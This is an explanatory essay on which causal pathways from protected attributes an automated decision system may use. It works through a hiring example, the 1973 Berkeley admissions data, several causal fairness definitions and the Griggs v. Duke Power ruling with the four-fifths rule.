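# Deciding which causal pathways an automated decision system may use

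## What a causal pathway is, and why data cannot say whether it is permitted

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to or how much to charge for insurance. Many countries restrict unequal treatment on the basis of race, sex, age and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes. A protected attribute can influence a decision through several routes, called causal pathways. A hiring program might use an applicant's race directly. It might use the applicant's schooling, and race affected which schools were open to them. Or it might use a home address that indicates race. Someone has to decide which of these pathways the program may use.

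Researchers who study fairness in algorithms draw causal diagrams, in which each arrow between two variables stands for an assumed causal influence. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) defines a causal pathway as a chain that follows the arrows from one variable to another. An arrow means only that one variable may influence the other. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because each one rules out an influence.

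### A hiring example

For example, a firm might receive applications from two groups, A and B, and check whether each applicant has a diploma. A causal diagram of this process has arrows from group to diploma, from diploma to the hiring decision, and directly from group to the decision. The diploma is a mediator, a variable on a pathway from the protected attribute (here, group) to the decision.

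Real diagrams usually need common causes as well. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) includes a hiring diagram in which a long historical process produces both a person's race and their family's economic position when they were born. Family position then affects education and hiring. Race does not cause family position here, but the two are correlated, so part of the difference in hiring between races comes from the history that produced both.

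A gap between two groups can therefore have three parts:

- The direct effect comes straight from the attribute. It is the change in the decision if the applicant's group were different and everything else, diploma included, stayed the same.
- The indirect effect comes through mediators. It is the change in the decision if the applicant had the diploma, or lack of one, that would have come with membership of the other group, while the firm still saw the original group.
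- The spurious effect comes from common causes, which lie causally before the attribute and not after it, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains.

"Spurious" is a technical term here, and the lost jobs are real. Most causal definitions of fairness nevertheless leave out the spurious part, and so permit it by default. Mitchell and colleagues note that research on health disparities includes it.

Suppose there are no common causes to account for. In group A 80% of applicants hold a diploma, and in group B 50% do. The firm hires 60% of diploma holders and 20% of the rest, regardless of group. It therefore hires 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of group A, and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of group B. The 12-point gap runs entirely through the diploma.

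Suppose the firm also lowers every group B applicant's chance of being hired by 5 percentage points. It now hires 35% of that group, and the gap between the groups is 17 points. Removing the deduction while leaving everyone's diplomas unchanged raises group B's rate from 35% to 40%, so the direct part of the gap is 5 points. Keeping the deduction but giving group B the same share of diplomas as group A raises group B's rate from 35% to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 15% = 47%, so the indirect part is 12 points.

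A different firm might ignore diplomas and simply hire fewer people from group B. The table sets its figures beside the other two.

| Hiring rule | Group A hired | Group B hired | Gap | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma rule only | 52% | 40% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Diploma rule, and 5 points off group B | 52% | 35% | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| No diploma rule, and 12 points off group B | 52% | 40% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

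Anyone who sees only the hiring rates cannot tell the pure diploma rule from the pure penalty on group B. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two such models for university admissions. Both produce a 14-point gap, one entirely through a mediator and the other entirely through direct use of sex. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) makes the general point that measures of association cannot uncover the mechanism behind a gap "even with unlimited data".

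If the records show who has a diploma, an analyst can compare diploma holders in group A with diploma holders in group B and find the 5-point difference. But this works only if no unrecorded factor affects both who earns a diploma and whom the firm hires. The analyst cannot confirm that from the hiring records and has to assume it when drawing the diagram.

The split is also often less clear in practice than in this example. Suppose the firm lowers the hiring rate for group B's diploma holders by 10 percentage points, leaves the rate for the group's other applicants unchanged, and again hires 35% of group B. If the analyst removes the penalty first and then equalises diplomas, the gap divides into 5 direct and 12 indirect points. In the opposite order, it divides into 8 direct and 9 indirect points. The analyst therefore has to choose a convention even when the diagram is settled and every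 number is known.

### Qualification or unequal schooling

This arithmetic does not show whether the 12 indirect points are acceptable. Two readers can agree on every arrow in the diagram and every figure in the table and still disagree about that. One reader sees the diploma as a qualification, since the firm wants people with a certain training and hires more of group A because more of them have it. The other points out that group B had worse schools, so the diploma rule adds a disadvantage in hiring to the one they already had in education.

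Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Humility* that education can be a legitimate mediator in one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. They add that a data set can bias the argument if it records how much education people have but not what education was open to them, because education then looks like a fact about the individual and the role of schools is left out.

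If the diploma pathway is permitted, the firm must drop its 5-point deduction but can still hire 52% of one group and 40% of the other. If the pathway is forbidden, the firm is responsible for the full 17-point gap and must also change the diploma rule.

More facts would narrow the disagreement. If people without diplomas turned out to do the job just as well, the first reader would have little reason to defend using diplomas. But if the diploma does predict good work, both readers can accept that and still disagree. The second can hold that employers should not pass on the effects of bad schools, and the first can reply that correcting those effects is not an employer's job.

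Some formal definitions of fairness fix in advance which pathways are permitted. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision stay the same had the person's protected attribute been different, which rules out both direct and indirect pathways. Under this definition, all 17 points in the example are unfair. Path-specific fairness is more flexible. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes it, the attribute may influence decisions along certain pathways but not others. The analyst measures a path-specific effect, the part of the attribute's effect that travels along a chosen set of pathways, and requires it to be zero for the forbidden ones. The method needs the list of permitted pathways as an input. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) states that institutions decide what goes on that list.

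In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification. In the example, the 5-point deduction is disparate treatment. The diploma rule may amount to disparate impact unless the firm can show business necessity, which roughly means a real connection between the rule and the job.

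Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to direct effects and disparate impact to indirect and spurious ones. The match is useful but inexact. For example, a firm that screens by postcode in order to keep group B out is treating people differently because of their group, even though the causal diagram of its program has no arrow directly from group to decision.

### Why deleting the attribute does not close the other pathways

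One remedy, called fairness through unawareness, is to withhold the protected attribute from the program. This removes an explicit rule such as the 5-point deduction but leaves the diploma pathway unchanged, so the program still hires 52% of one group and 40% of the other.

Deleting the group column can also bring the penalty back. Many decision programs are statistical models that engineers fit to past decisions, and those decisions may contain the penalty. Suppose that 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the east of the city, that the groups are the same size, and that address is otherwise unrelated to schooling or the job. The engineers delete the group column and fit the model to the firm's old decisions, using diploma and district. Among people with equal schooling, the firm used to hire fewer from the east because most of them belonged to group B, so the fitted model gives easterners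 a lower score. On these figures, group B applicants end up on average about 3 points behind equally schooled applicants from group A, which is more than half of the old penalty.

District is a proxy here, a variable that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. A proxy can also be a combination of variables. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of names on résumés and a person's browsing history, whose entries reveal sex only in combination. Location is the standard example in hiring, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses it to explain why leaving sex and ethnicity off résumés does not make the decisions fair.

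Deleting the proxies too would mean deleting the diploma, which is also a proxy by any statistical test. With equal numbers in each group, about 62% of diploma holders belong to group A, compared with 29% of people without one. A rule that removed every variable correlated with group would also remove most other qualifications. To keep the diploma and drop the district, someone has to decide that the diploma belongs in a hiring decision and the district does not, and the strength of the correlation does not justify that choice. If the firm deleted the group column from its records altogether, nobody could calculate the gap or any of its parts.

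### What the diagram is, how large the effects are, and what is permitted

Disputes about fairness often run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Which causal diagram is right is a question of fact, but data alone seldom settle it. Zanna and colleagues applied three standard procedures for inferring a diagram from data, called PC, GES and FCI, to the Adult data set, a widely used collection of American records on work, education and income. PC produced a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect pathways, including ones through marital status and working hours. GES kept the direct arrow from sex but found no pathway from race to salary. FCI gave only one fully directed pathway from the attributes under study, from marital status to salary, and left the rest unresolved. No pathway from a protected attribute appeared in all three diagrams. Knowledge of the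 labour market could rule out some of them, but that means turning to experts, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that experts may not agree.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a test of résumé-screening programs, treats address as a mediator that race can influence, and classifies the pathway through it as forbidden. Plečko and Bareinboim instead list zip code among the common causes, which race does not influence. On that reading, any gap that comes through address is spurious, and a rule about mediators would not apply to it.

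An even more basic dispute concerns what it means to imagine someone's race being different. Mitchell and colleagues report that some theorists, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accept such a supposition as it stands, while others accept it only when it describes a change someone could actually make, such as replacing the name on a résumé. Changing the name does not change the applicant's schooling, so on the narrower view the pathway from race through the diploma is not an effect of race.

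How large each effect is is also a question of fact, and answering it requires a diagram. With a diagram and good data, an analyst can often work out the size, as in the example. But some effects cannot be computed from observational data, which are records of what happened without any experiment.

Better data can inform the decision about which pathways to permit, but it cannot make that decision. Suk faces the same problem in work on the fairness of educational tests. A difference in scores counts as permissible if it passes through real ability and as bias if it bypasses ability, but Suk adds that this division needs "substantive and normative judgments" about what the test measures and what it is for.

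The usual mistake is to answer one of these questions and claim to have answered another. "Education explains the gap" describes the size of an effect, but people regularly take it to mean that the gap is fair, which follows only if the education pathway is permitted. Similarly, an auditor who reports no unfair effect may have found a small effect, or may have found a large one and classified its pathway as permitted.

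Causal analysis "relocates rather than removes" the value judgment, as Zanna and colleagues put it. Mitchell and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a diagram with its permitted pathways marked lets others see the judgment and dispute it. That seems right, provided that someone with the standing to make the judgment has made it, and not an engineer by default while choosing the variables. The cases that follow differ mainly in who decided which pathways were permitted: a court, a legislature, voters, a regulator, a company, a review panel or the public.

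## Graduate admissions at Berkeley: does choice of department count?

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined whether the university had discriminated against women. Although people made these decisions, researchers who study fairness in algorithms still return to the case because the gap depends on one mediator, the department each person applied to.

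Berkeley's departments chose their own students, so the three researchers compared men with women within each of 85 departments, and the gap largely disappeared. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount the explanation that women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, and men to easier ones. The 1975 study found "no pattern of discrimination on the part of the admissions committee".

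The six largest departments received over a third of the applications, and most later discussions cover only these six. The percentages below appear on the University of Pennsylvania teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*. The counts come from *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* and the totals in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*.

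| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) |

Men's overall admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's, yet women had the higher rate in four of the six departments. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because about half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. If men and women had each applied to the departments in the same proportions as all 4,526 applicants combined, the departments would have admitted 39% of the men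 and 43% of the women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European discrimination law, uses the Berkeley figures to demonstrate a measure called conditional demographic parity, which compares groups after sorting people by another variable. Sorting the applicants by department removes the apparent bias. By holding department fixed, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell treated the pathway through department as permitted, and their conclusion about the admissions committees depends on that choice.

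### Splitting the gap into direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl, whose causal diagrams this research uses, proposed a thought experiment for measuring direct discrimination at Berkeley, in which every woman keeps her choice of department but writes "male" on the form. The resulting change in the admission rate is the natural direct effect. The natural indirect effect is the change in the rate if women still write "female" but apply to the departments they would have chosen as men.

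Let D(woman) be the department an applicant would choose as a woman, and D(man) the department the same applicant would choose as a man. Let Y be the decision, with Y = 1 for admission. Then Y(man, D(woman)) is the decision if the applicant applied to the department they would choose as a woman, but the department saw them as a man.

Natural direct effect = P[Y(man, D(woman)) = 1] − P[Y(woman, D(woman)) = 1]

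Natural indirect effect = P[Y(woman, D(man)) = 1] − P[Y(woman, D(woman)) = 1]

Nobody can observe these imagined applicants. But if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the decision, the formulas reduce to sums over the departments d, which need only the figures in the table:

Natural direct effect = Σ [P(admitted | man, d) − P(admitted | woman, d)] × P(d | woman)

Natural indirect effect = Σ P(admitted | woman, d) × [P(d | man) − P(d | woman)]

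Department A admitted 89 of the 108 women who applied. At the men's admission rate, 512 out of 825, it would have admitted 67 of them, the figure needed for the direct effect. If the 1,835 women had chosen departments as the men did, 825 out of every 2,691 of them, or 563 women, would have applied to A. At the women's admission rate of 89 out of 108, the department would have admitted 464 of them, the figure needed for the indirect effect. The table repeats both calculations for every department.

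| Department | Women admitted in fact | Women's departments, men's rates | Men's departments, women's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 67 | 464 |
| B | 17 | 16 | 260 |
| C | 202 | 219 | 75 |
| D | 131 | 124 | 99 |
| E | 94 | 109 | 31 |
| F | 24 | 20 | 18 |
| All 1,835 women | 557 | 555 | 947 |

The direct effect is a loss of two admissions among 1,835 women, or 0.1 percentage points, so writing "male" on the form would have made almost no difference on average. The indirect effect is a gain of 390 admissions, or 21 percentage points.

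These two numbers do not add up to the 14-point gap. If women had applied to departments in the same proportions as men, 52% would have been admitted, compared with 45% of men, mainly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate. The direct effect is therefore −7 points when measured on the men's choice of departments, and the gap is the indirect effect of 21 points minus 7. But the direct effect is almost zero when measured on the women's choice, which makes the indirect effect 14 points. As in the hiring example, the order in which the analyst makes the two changes affects the answer, including whether the direct effect is large enough to mention.

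The figure near zero is also an average that hides differences between departments. At the men's rates, department A would have admitted 22 fewer women, while C and E together would have admitted 32 more. The gaps in C and E are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in A is much too large. Bhadane and colleagues point out that if one department favours men and another favours women, the natural direct effect can be zero even though neither treats its applicants fairly.

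The same method works for a diagram of any size. Let Π be the set of pathways under study, and let a and a′ be two values of the protected attribute. The analyst first computes every variable in causal order with the attribute set to a. The analyst then recomputes each variable with the attribute set to a′, using a cause's new value if the arrow from that cause to the variable lies on a pathway in Π, and its old value otherwise. The resulting decision is Y(Π; a, a′).

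Path-specific effect = P[Y(Π; a, a′) = 1] − P[Y(a) = 1]

This is the natural direct effect when Π contains the single arrow from sex to decision, and the natural indirect effect when Π contains the pathway through department. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* gives a longer example, in which race affects a college applicant's educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the test score. The analyst can isolate the direct pathway from opportunities to the score, which might reflect paid test coaching, by recomputing the score with the other group's opportunities while keeping the applicant's preparation unchanged.

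### What the admissions table cannot rule out

In an exchange with Bickel published in 1977, the statistician William Kruskal challenged the assumption about unrecorded factors, using applicants' state of residence as his example. Ability could be another such factor. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, suggests that women who applied to engineering schools in 1973 may have been better qualified than the male applicants.

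Suppose that half of the men who apply to a department are strong applicants and half are weak, but that only strong women dare to apply. The department admits 80% of the strong men, 20% of the weak men and 50% of the women. Its overall admission rate is then 50% for both sexes, although a strong woman's chance of admission is 30 percentage points lower than a strong man's.

Bhadane and colleagues tested whether the Berkeley figures could have come from a model that allows for a hidden factor of this kind but has no arrow from sex to the decision. Figures from such a model must meet a condition that Pearl derived in 1995. For each department, the condition uses the share of all male applicants to Berkeley who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women. The larger of these two shares, plus the larger of the two corresponding shares for rejected applicants, may not exceed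 1. The Berkeley figures met the condition in every one of a million simulated draws, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable".

But figures like these could not have failed the test, because no single department attracted enough of the applicants. The highest total is 0.32, in department C, and it would have been only 0.44 even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The table is therefore no evidence for or against discrimination by the departments if hidden factors of unlimited strength are allowed. To learn more, an investigator would need the applicants' grades and test scores, or would have to argue that the hidden factor was weak.

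### Four definitions and the list each one needs

Between 2017 and 2019 researchers turned these ideas into definitions of fairness for automated decisions, often with Berkeley as an example.

Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed counterfactual fairness, which forbids direct and indirect pathways alike, in 2017. For an applicant with recorded characteristics x and sex s, and for the other sex s′, it requires:

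P[Y(s′) = 1 | x, s] = P[Y(s) = 1 | x, s]

A woman who applied to department C but would have applied to A as a man therefore has grounds for complaint, even if C treats the sexes identically. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the Berkeley setting this definition implies equal overall admission rates, so the 14-point gap alone violates it. Kusner's group also gave a second version in an appendix, using the Berkeley case as motivation. In that version, the analyst names the unfair pathways, and the comparison can hold the applicant's choice of department fixed.

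Kilbertus and colleagues, also in 2017, used what they called resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some pathway reaches it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. If department is a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision can be unresolved discrimination. They also gave a definition based on proxies, variables that should not carry the attribute's influence. It requires the decision to stay the same when someone sets the proxy to a different value. An analyst who called department a proxy would require every department at Berkeley to have the same admission rate.

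Nabi and Shpitser (2018) defined discrimination as an effect along forbidden pathways. Their method is to find the statistical model that fits the data best while keeping this effect within set limits, usually around zero. The effect is an average over the population, so the estimate for the direct pathway at Berkeley would depend on whose choice of departments the analyst used. It would be −0.1 percentage points with the women's choices and −7 with the men's.

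Chiappa (2019) applied the idea to individuals and called it path-specific counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair under this definition if the person would have received the same one had their sex been different only along the unfair pathways. If only the direct pathway is unfair, a woman who applied to C still applies to C in the imagined case, and only the department's view of her sex changes, so her complaint about department A no longer applies.

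None of these definitions can establish whether department choice is an acceptable pathway. Counterfactual fairness permits no pathways, and the other three require someone to specify which are allowed. Kilbertus and colleagues do not say whose acceptance makes a variable resolving, Nabi and Shpitser leave the choice of forbidden pathways to domain knowledge, and Chiappa takes the unfair pathways as given. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, revisits the Berkeley case and concludes that fairness there means addressing the reasons for women's choice of department and "applying value judgements", but it does not say who should make those judgements.

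*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* names the admissions committee as one body that could decide which causal pathways are legitimate. The committee may accept race's effect through college preparation but reject its effect through test coaching. A committee knows which qualifications its courses demand, but it is a poor judge of its own admissions. For employers, American courts now make part of this decision through the doctrine of business necessity.

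### Was the choice of department innocent?

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell cleared the admissions committees and blamed the disparity on what happened to women before they applied. In a passage that *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* quotes, they wrote that socialisation and education pushed women towards fields "generally more crowded, less productive of completed degrees, and less well funded". Later retellings often include only the finding about the committees.

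The word "choice" also covers only part of the pathway, which has two arrows. One runs from sex to department and stands for whatever leads women and men to apply to different departments. The other runs from department to admission and stands for how many places each department has relative to its number of applicants. The indirect effect needs both arrows, so it would be zero if women had applied to each department in the same proportions as men, or if everyone had applied where they did but all six departments had admitted the same share of their applicants, about 39%. Applicants chose where to apply, but the university and its funders decided how many students each department could take.

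This matters if departments that attract women get less money. James, Buelow and colleagues (2024) report that pattern in present-day research, for men in those disciplines as well as women, in *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates*. Their study does not concern Berkeley in 1973, but it makes it hard to assume that a department is crowded only because it is popular. If a university keeps departments small because women study there, it discriminates on the basis of sex, even if every committee treats its male and female applicants alike and the direct effect is exactly zero.

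A different difficulty arises if a department's professors discourage the women who visit, and most of those women apply elsewhere. The department has then helped to cause the effect of sex on choice of department, even though its admissions committee may treat the women who do apply well. The simple diagram represents this discouragement and a real preference for another subject with the same arrow, so an analyst can't permit one and forbid the other. To separate them, the analyst would need to add a variable for how the department treated visitors and have data on it, and the admissions data would still leave out women who applied nowhere.

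Whether to permit the department pathway therefore depends partly on whose conduct is under review. A department's admissions committee cannot change who applies or how many places it has, so it is reasonable to hold department fixed when judging its decisions. The same evidence does not clear the university, which set the number of places and may have influenced who applied. An automated system that selected applicants for the whole university would be in the same position as the university.

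### The objection that sex and its effects are not separate things

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject the diagram itself in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Drawing an arrow from sex to department assumes that they are two separate things, joined by a mechanism that someone could in principle switch off without disturbing the rest of the diagram. This assumption is called modularity. Natural direct and indirect effects depend on it because each changes one pathway and leaves the others unchanged.

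They explain the difficulty with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, so a diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to each would wrongly show them as effects. If all Catholics began attending Saturday synagogue services instead, it would make little sense to suppose that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive rather than causal. A cause comes before its effect and exists apart from it, while a constitutive feature helps make the thing what it is, as two hydrogen atoms help make a water molecule.

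They hold that sex, as a social status, works in the same way. Part of that status is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men and guide girls away from it. On this view, the pathway through department is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, so an analyst who holds department fixed removes part of what is being studied.

Their argument for this view starts with a hypothetical admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejection is irrational and unkind, but it is not discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them for their earlobes would become discrimination. So the facts that diagrams show as indirect effects of sex are the same facts that make the direct effect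 wrong. If that is right, it is arbitrary for a rule to forbid the direct pathway and permit the indirect ones.

One answer, which *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* mentions, is to study only the sex that a committee perceives. Pearl's thought experiment with the form is an example. This approach gives the direct effect a clear meaning without a theory of what sex is, but it doesn't clarify the indirect effect.

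Pearl has also answered earlier critics of modularity, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist James Heckman, by arguing that a theorist can reason about an intervention that is not physically possible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the problem they raise is conceptual. They compare it to taking a hydrogen atom away from a water molecule, which leaves a different substance and no water to study. The analogy is strong for changes to a whole society but weaker for a single applicant. One woman who applies to physics instead of English does not change what it means to be a woman, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can be Catholic and reject papal infallibility.

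An admissions audit mostly concerns changes on that small scale, so the objection seems to me too strong as a reason not to measure them.

The 21-point indirect effect assumes a larger change if read as a forecast for all women at once. Department A would have had to admit 976 people instead of 601, and its admission rates could not have stayed the same.

An auditor can measure the direct effect of the word "female" on a form without settling what sex is. Part of the objection still holds, though. Even if that effect is small or zero, it does not follow that women had a fair chance, because the disadvantage may attach to the subjects that women study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would keep diagrams but use them to show what makes up a social category, so that people can argue about which parts of it a decision may act on. That argument would be another way to draw up the list of permitted pathways.

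### What a ban on pathways can cost

Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that, for most causal definitions of fairness, a college that obeys the definition will almost always end up with results that nobody in a broad class of decision-makers would choose.

In their main example, the value of admitting an applicant with recorded characteristics x is

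u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [1 if the applicant is from the under-represented group, otherwise 0]

The non-negative number λ measures how much a decision-maker values diversity. The theorem covers any set of decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree to any extent about the balance between groups. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that they all prefer.

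For path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness, the theorem has these conditions:

- Every group contains some applicants worth admitting.
- Applicants' values spread out smoothly, so that no block of applicants has exactly the same value. The values an applicant would have as a member of each group must also vary together in this smooth way.
- The fairness requirement applies separately within a finite number of categories of applicant, and at least two of these categories contain members of every group.

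Under these conditions, for almost every possible population of applicants, every policy that satisfies the definition is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term that allows exceptions, but only ones as rare as a dart landing on one exact point. Similar results hold for some definitions that compare outcomes. One of these requires the college to admit the same proportion of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and to do the same among those who would not.

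The reason is that a policy that is not dominated has too few numbers to adjust. It must set one cut-off per group and admit everyone above it. With two groups there are only two cut-offs, and because places are limited, lowering one means raising the other. The fairness definition adds further equations, which the cut-offs can satisfy only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would mean they no longer did.

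The admissions example has 100,000 hypothetical applicants, places for half of them, and λ set at one quarter. About a third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowers the group's average preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and forbids the pathway from race through opportunities directly to the score. The best policy that satisfies this rule is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50% chance of admission. Other policies would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class.

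A second theorem explains the lottery. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, the fairness rule requires that chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. The average can equal the maximum only if all those people have the maximum chance too. If any applicant could have had any score in the other group, the same reasoning applies to everyone, so all applicants must have the same chance. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. The result fails if race changes every applicant's score by the same fixed amount, because the college can then correct for it with different cut-offs. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform effect would be unusual.

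The stated conditions for these results exclude a rule that requires only a population average, such as the direct effect computed for Berkeley, to be zero, because that rule has a single category. They also exclude a ban on the direct pathway alone if the chance of graduating depends only on the test score, because changing an applicant's group then shifts their value by the fixed amount λ. The lottery results from forbidding a pathway through a mediator and requiring fairness for each combination of race and score.

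The theorem also covers only decision-makers who judge a policy by who graduates and who gets in. It does not show that someone is wrong to think a college should not pass on the effects of unequal schooling, even if fewer students graduate as a result. Moreover, the undominated policies generally have a separate cut-off for each racial group. An American college could hardly adopt them, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

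Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer that colleges compare the likely results of different policies and include their preference for diversity directly in the value formula. A college that does this no longer needs a list of permitted pathways, but someone has to set λ.

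## Griggs v. Duke Power: the courts and Congress define business necessity

The diploma rule in the hiring example resembles one that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company openly assigned jobs there by race. Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the other four departments. Thirteen of the 14 Black employees sued over the rules that followed.

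Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma for a first job in any department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black employees to Labor in 1965, it began to require a diploma for transfers out of that department too. On July 2, 1965, the day the federal law against job discrimination took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work anywhere but Labor. From September, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for some transfers by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

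The opinion (reproduced in FindLaw, 2024) contains few figures on the plant's own applicants. The Court relied on the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It also cited a case in which 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the two the company used. The justices attributed these gaps to the state's schools, writing that the Black employees had "long received inferior education in segregated schools". Two years earlier the Court had barred a literacy test for voters in North Carolina for the same reason.

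Two lower courts had let the requirements stand. The trial court held that the law did not cover the effects of earlier discrimination, and the appeals court found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–0. It accepted that the company meant no harm, and noted that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But the Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is related to job performance, a test the Court called "business necessity."

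Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted good work, and a vice president testified only that they would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were doing the same jobs well. Between July 1965 and November 1966, the share of non-graduates among promoted white employees was nearly the same as their share among all white employees. This comparison was possible only because the company had exempted its existing white staff from the rule.

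The decision partly settles the dispute between the two readers of the hiring example. Even where schooling was unequal, an employer could keep a diploma requirement if it proved that graduates did the job better. The Court wrote that Congress did not intend to "guarantee a job to every person regardless of qualifications". The decision therefore supports the reader who objects to passing on the effects of bad schools, but only if the diploma has no proven connection with the job.

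### Who must prove what

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the law at issue in *Griggs*, now contains a three-step burden-shifting test, in which the duty to prove something passes between the two sides. That duty includes a burden of production, which means bringing some evidence, and a burden of persuasion, which means convincing the court. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of persuasion loses. At each step, the Act places both burdens on the same side.

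| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The diploma rule produces hiring rates of 52% and 40% |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity | People with diplomas do this job better |
| 3 | Plaintiff | Another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and the employer refuses to adopt it | A sample of the work would identify equally good workers with a smaller gap |

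A plaintiff must normally isolate the practice that causes the gap, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The Act does not define business necessity, so courts must decide what it requires.

Nor does the Act set a minimum size for the gap. Federal agencies supplied a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, and other agencies issued in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For the diploma rule, the calculation is:

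Group B's rate ÷ group A's rate = 40% ÷ 52% = 0.77

This is below 0.80, so the agencies would expect the firm to justify the rule. If group A's rate stayed the same, the firm would have to hire at least 41.6% of group B to reach the threshold. The ratios in *Griggs* are much lower, at 12 ÷ 34 = 0.35 for diplomas and 6 ÷ 58 = 0.10 for the tests.

The rule measures a ratio, so a firm that hired 92% of one group and 80% of the other would pass at 0.87, although that gap is also 12 points. The rule is also unreliable for small samples. If 25 people from each group apply and the firm hires 13 from group A and 10 from group B, the ratio is again 0.77, but one more hire from group B would raise it to 0.85. With 10,000 applicants from each group, a firm with hiring rates of 52% and 48% would pass at 0.92, although a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines therefore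 allow the agencies to disregard large gaps in small samples and to act on smaller gaps that are both statistically and practically significant.

Xiang observes in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that machine learning researchers often cite the four-fifths rule as the legal standard for disparate impact. The rule covers only the first step of a disparate impact case, and the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains that the guidelines that contain it do not bind the courts even on that step. The government has planned to withdraw the guidelines, but the Labor Department's copy was still in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, in June 2026.

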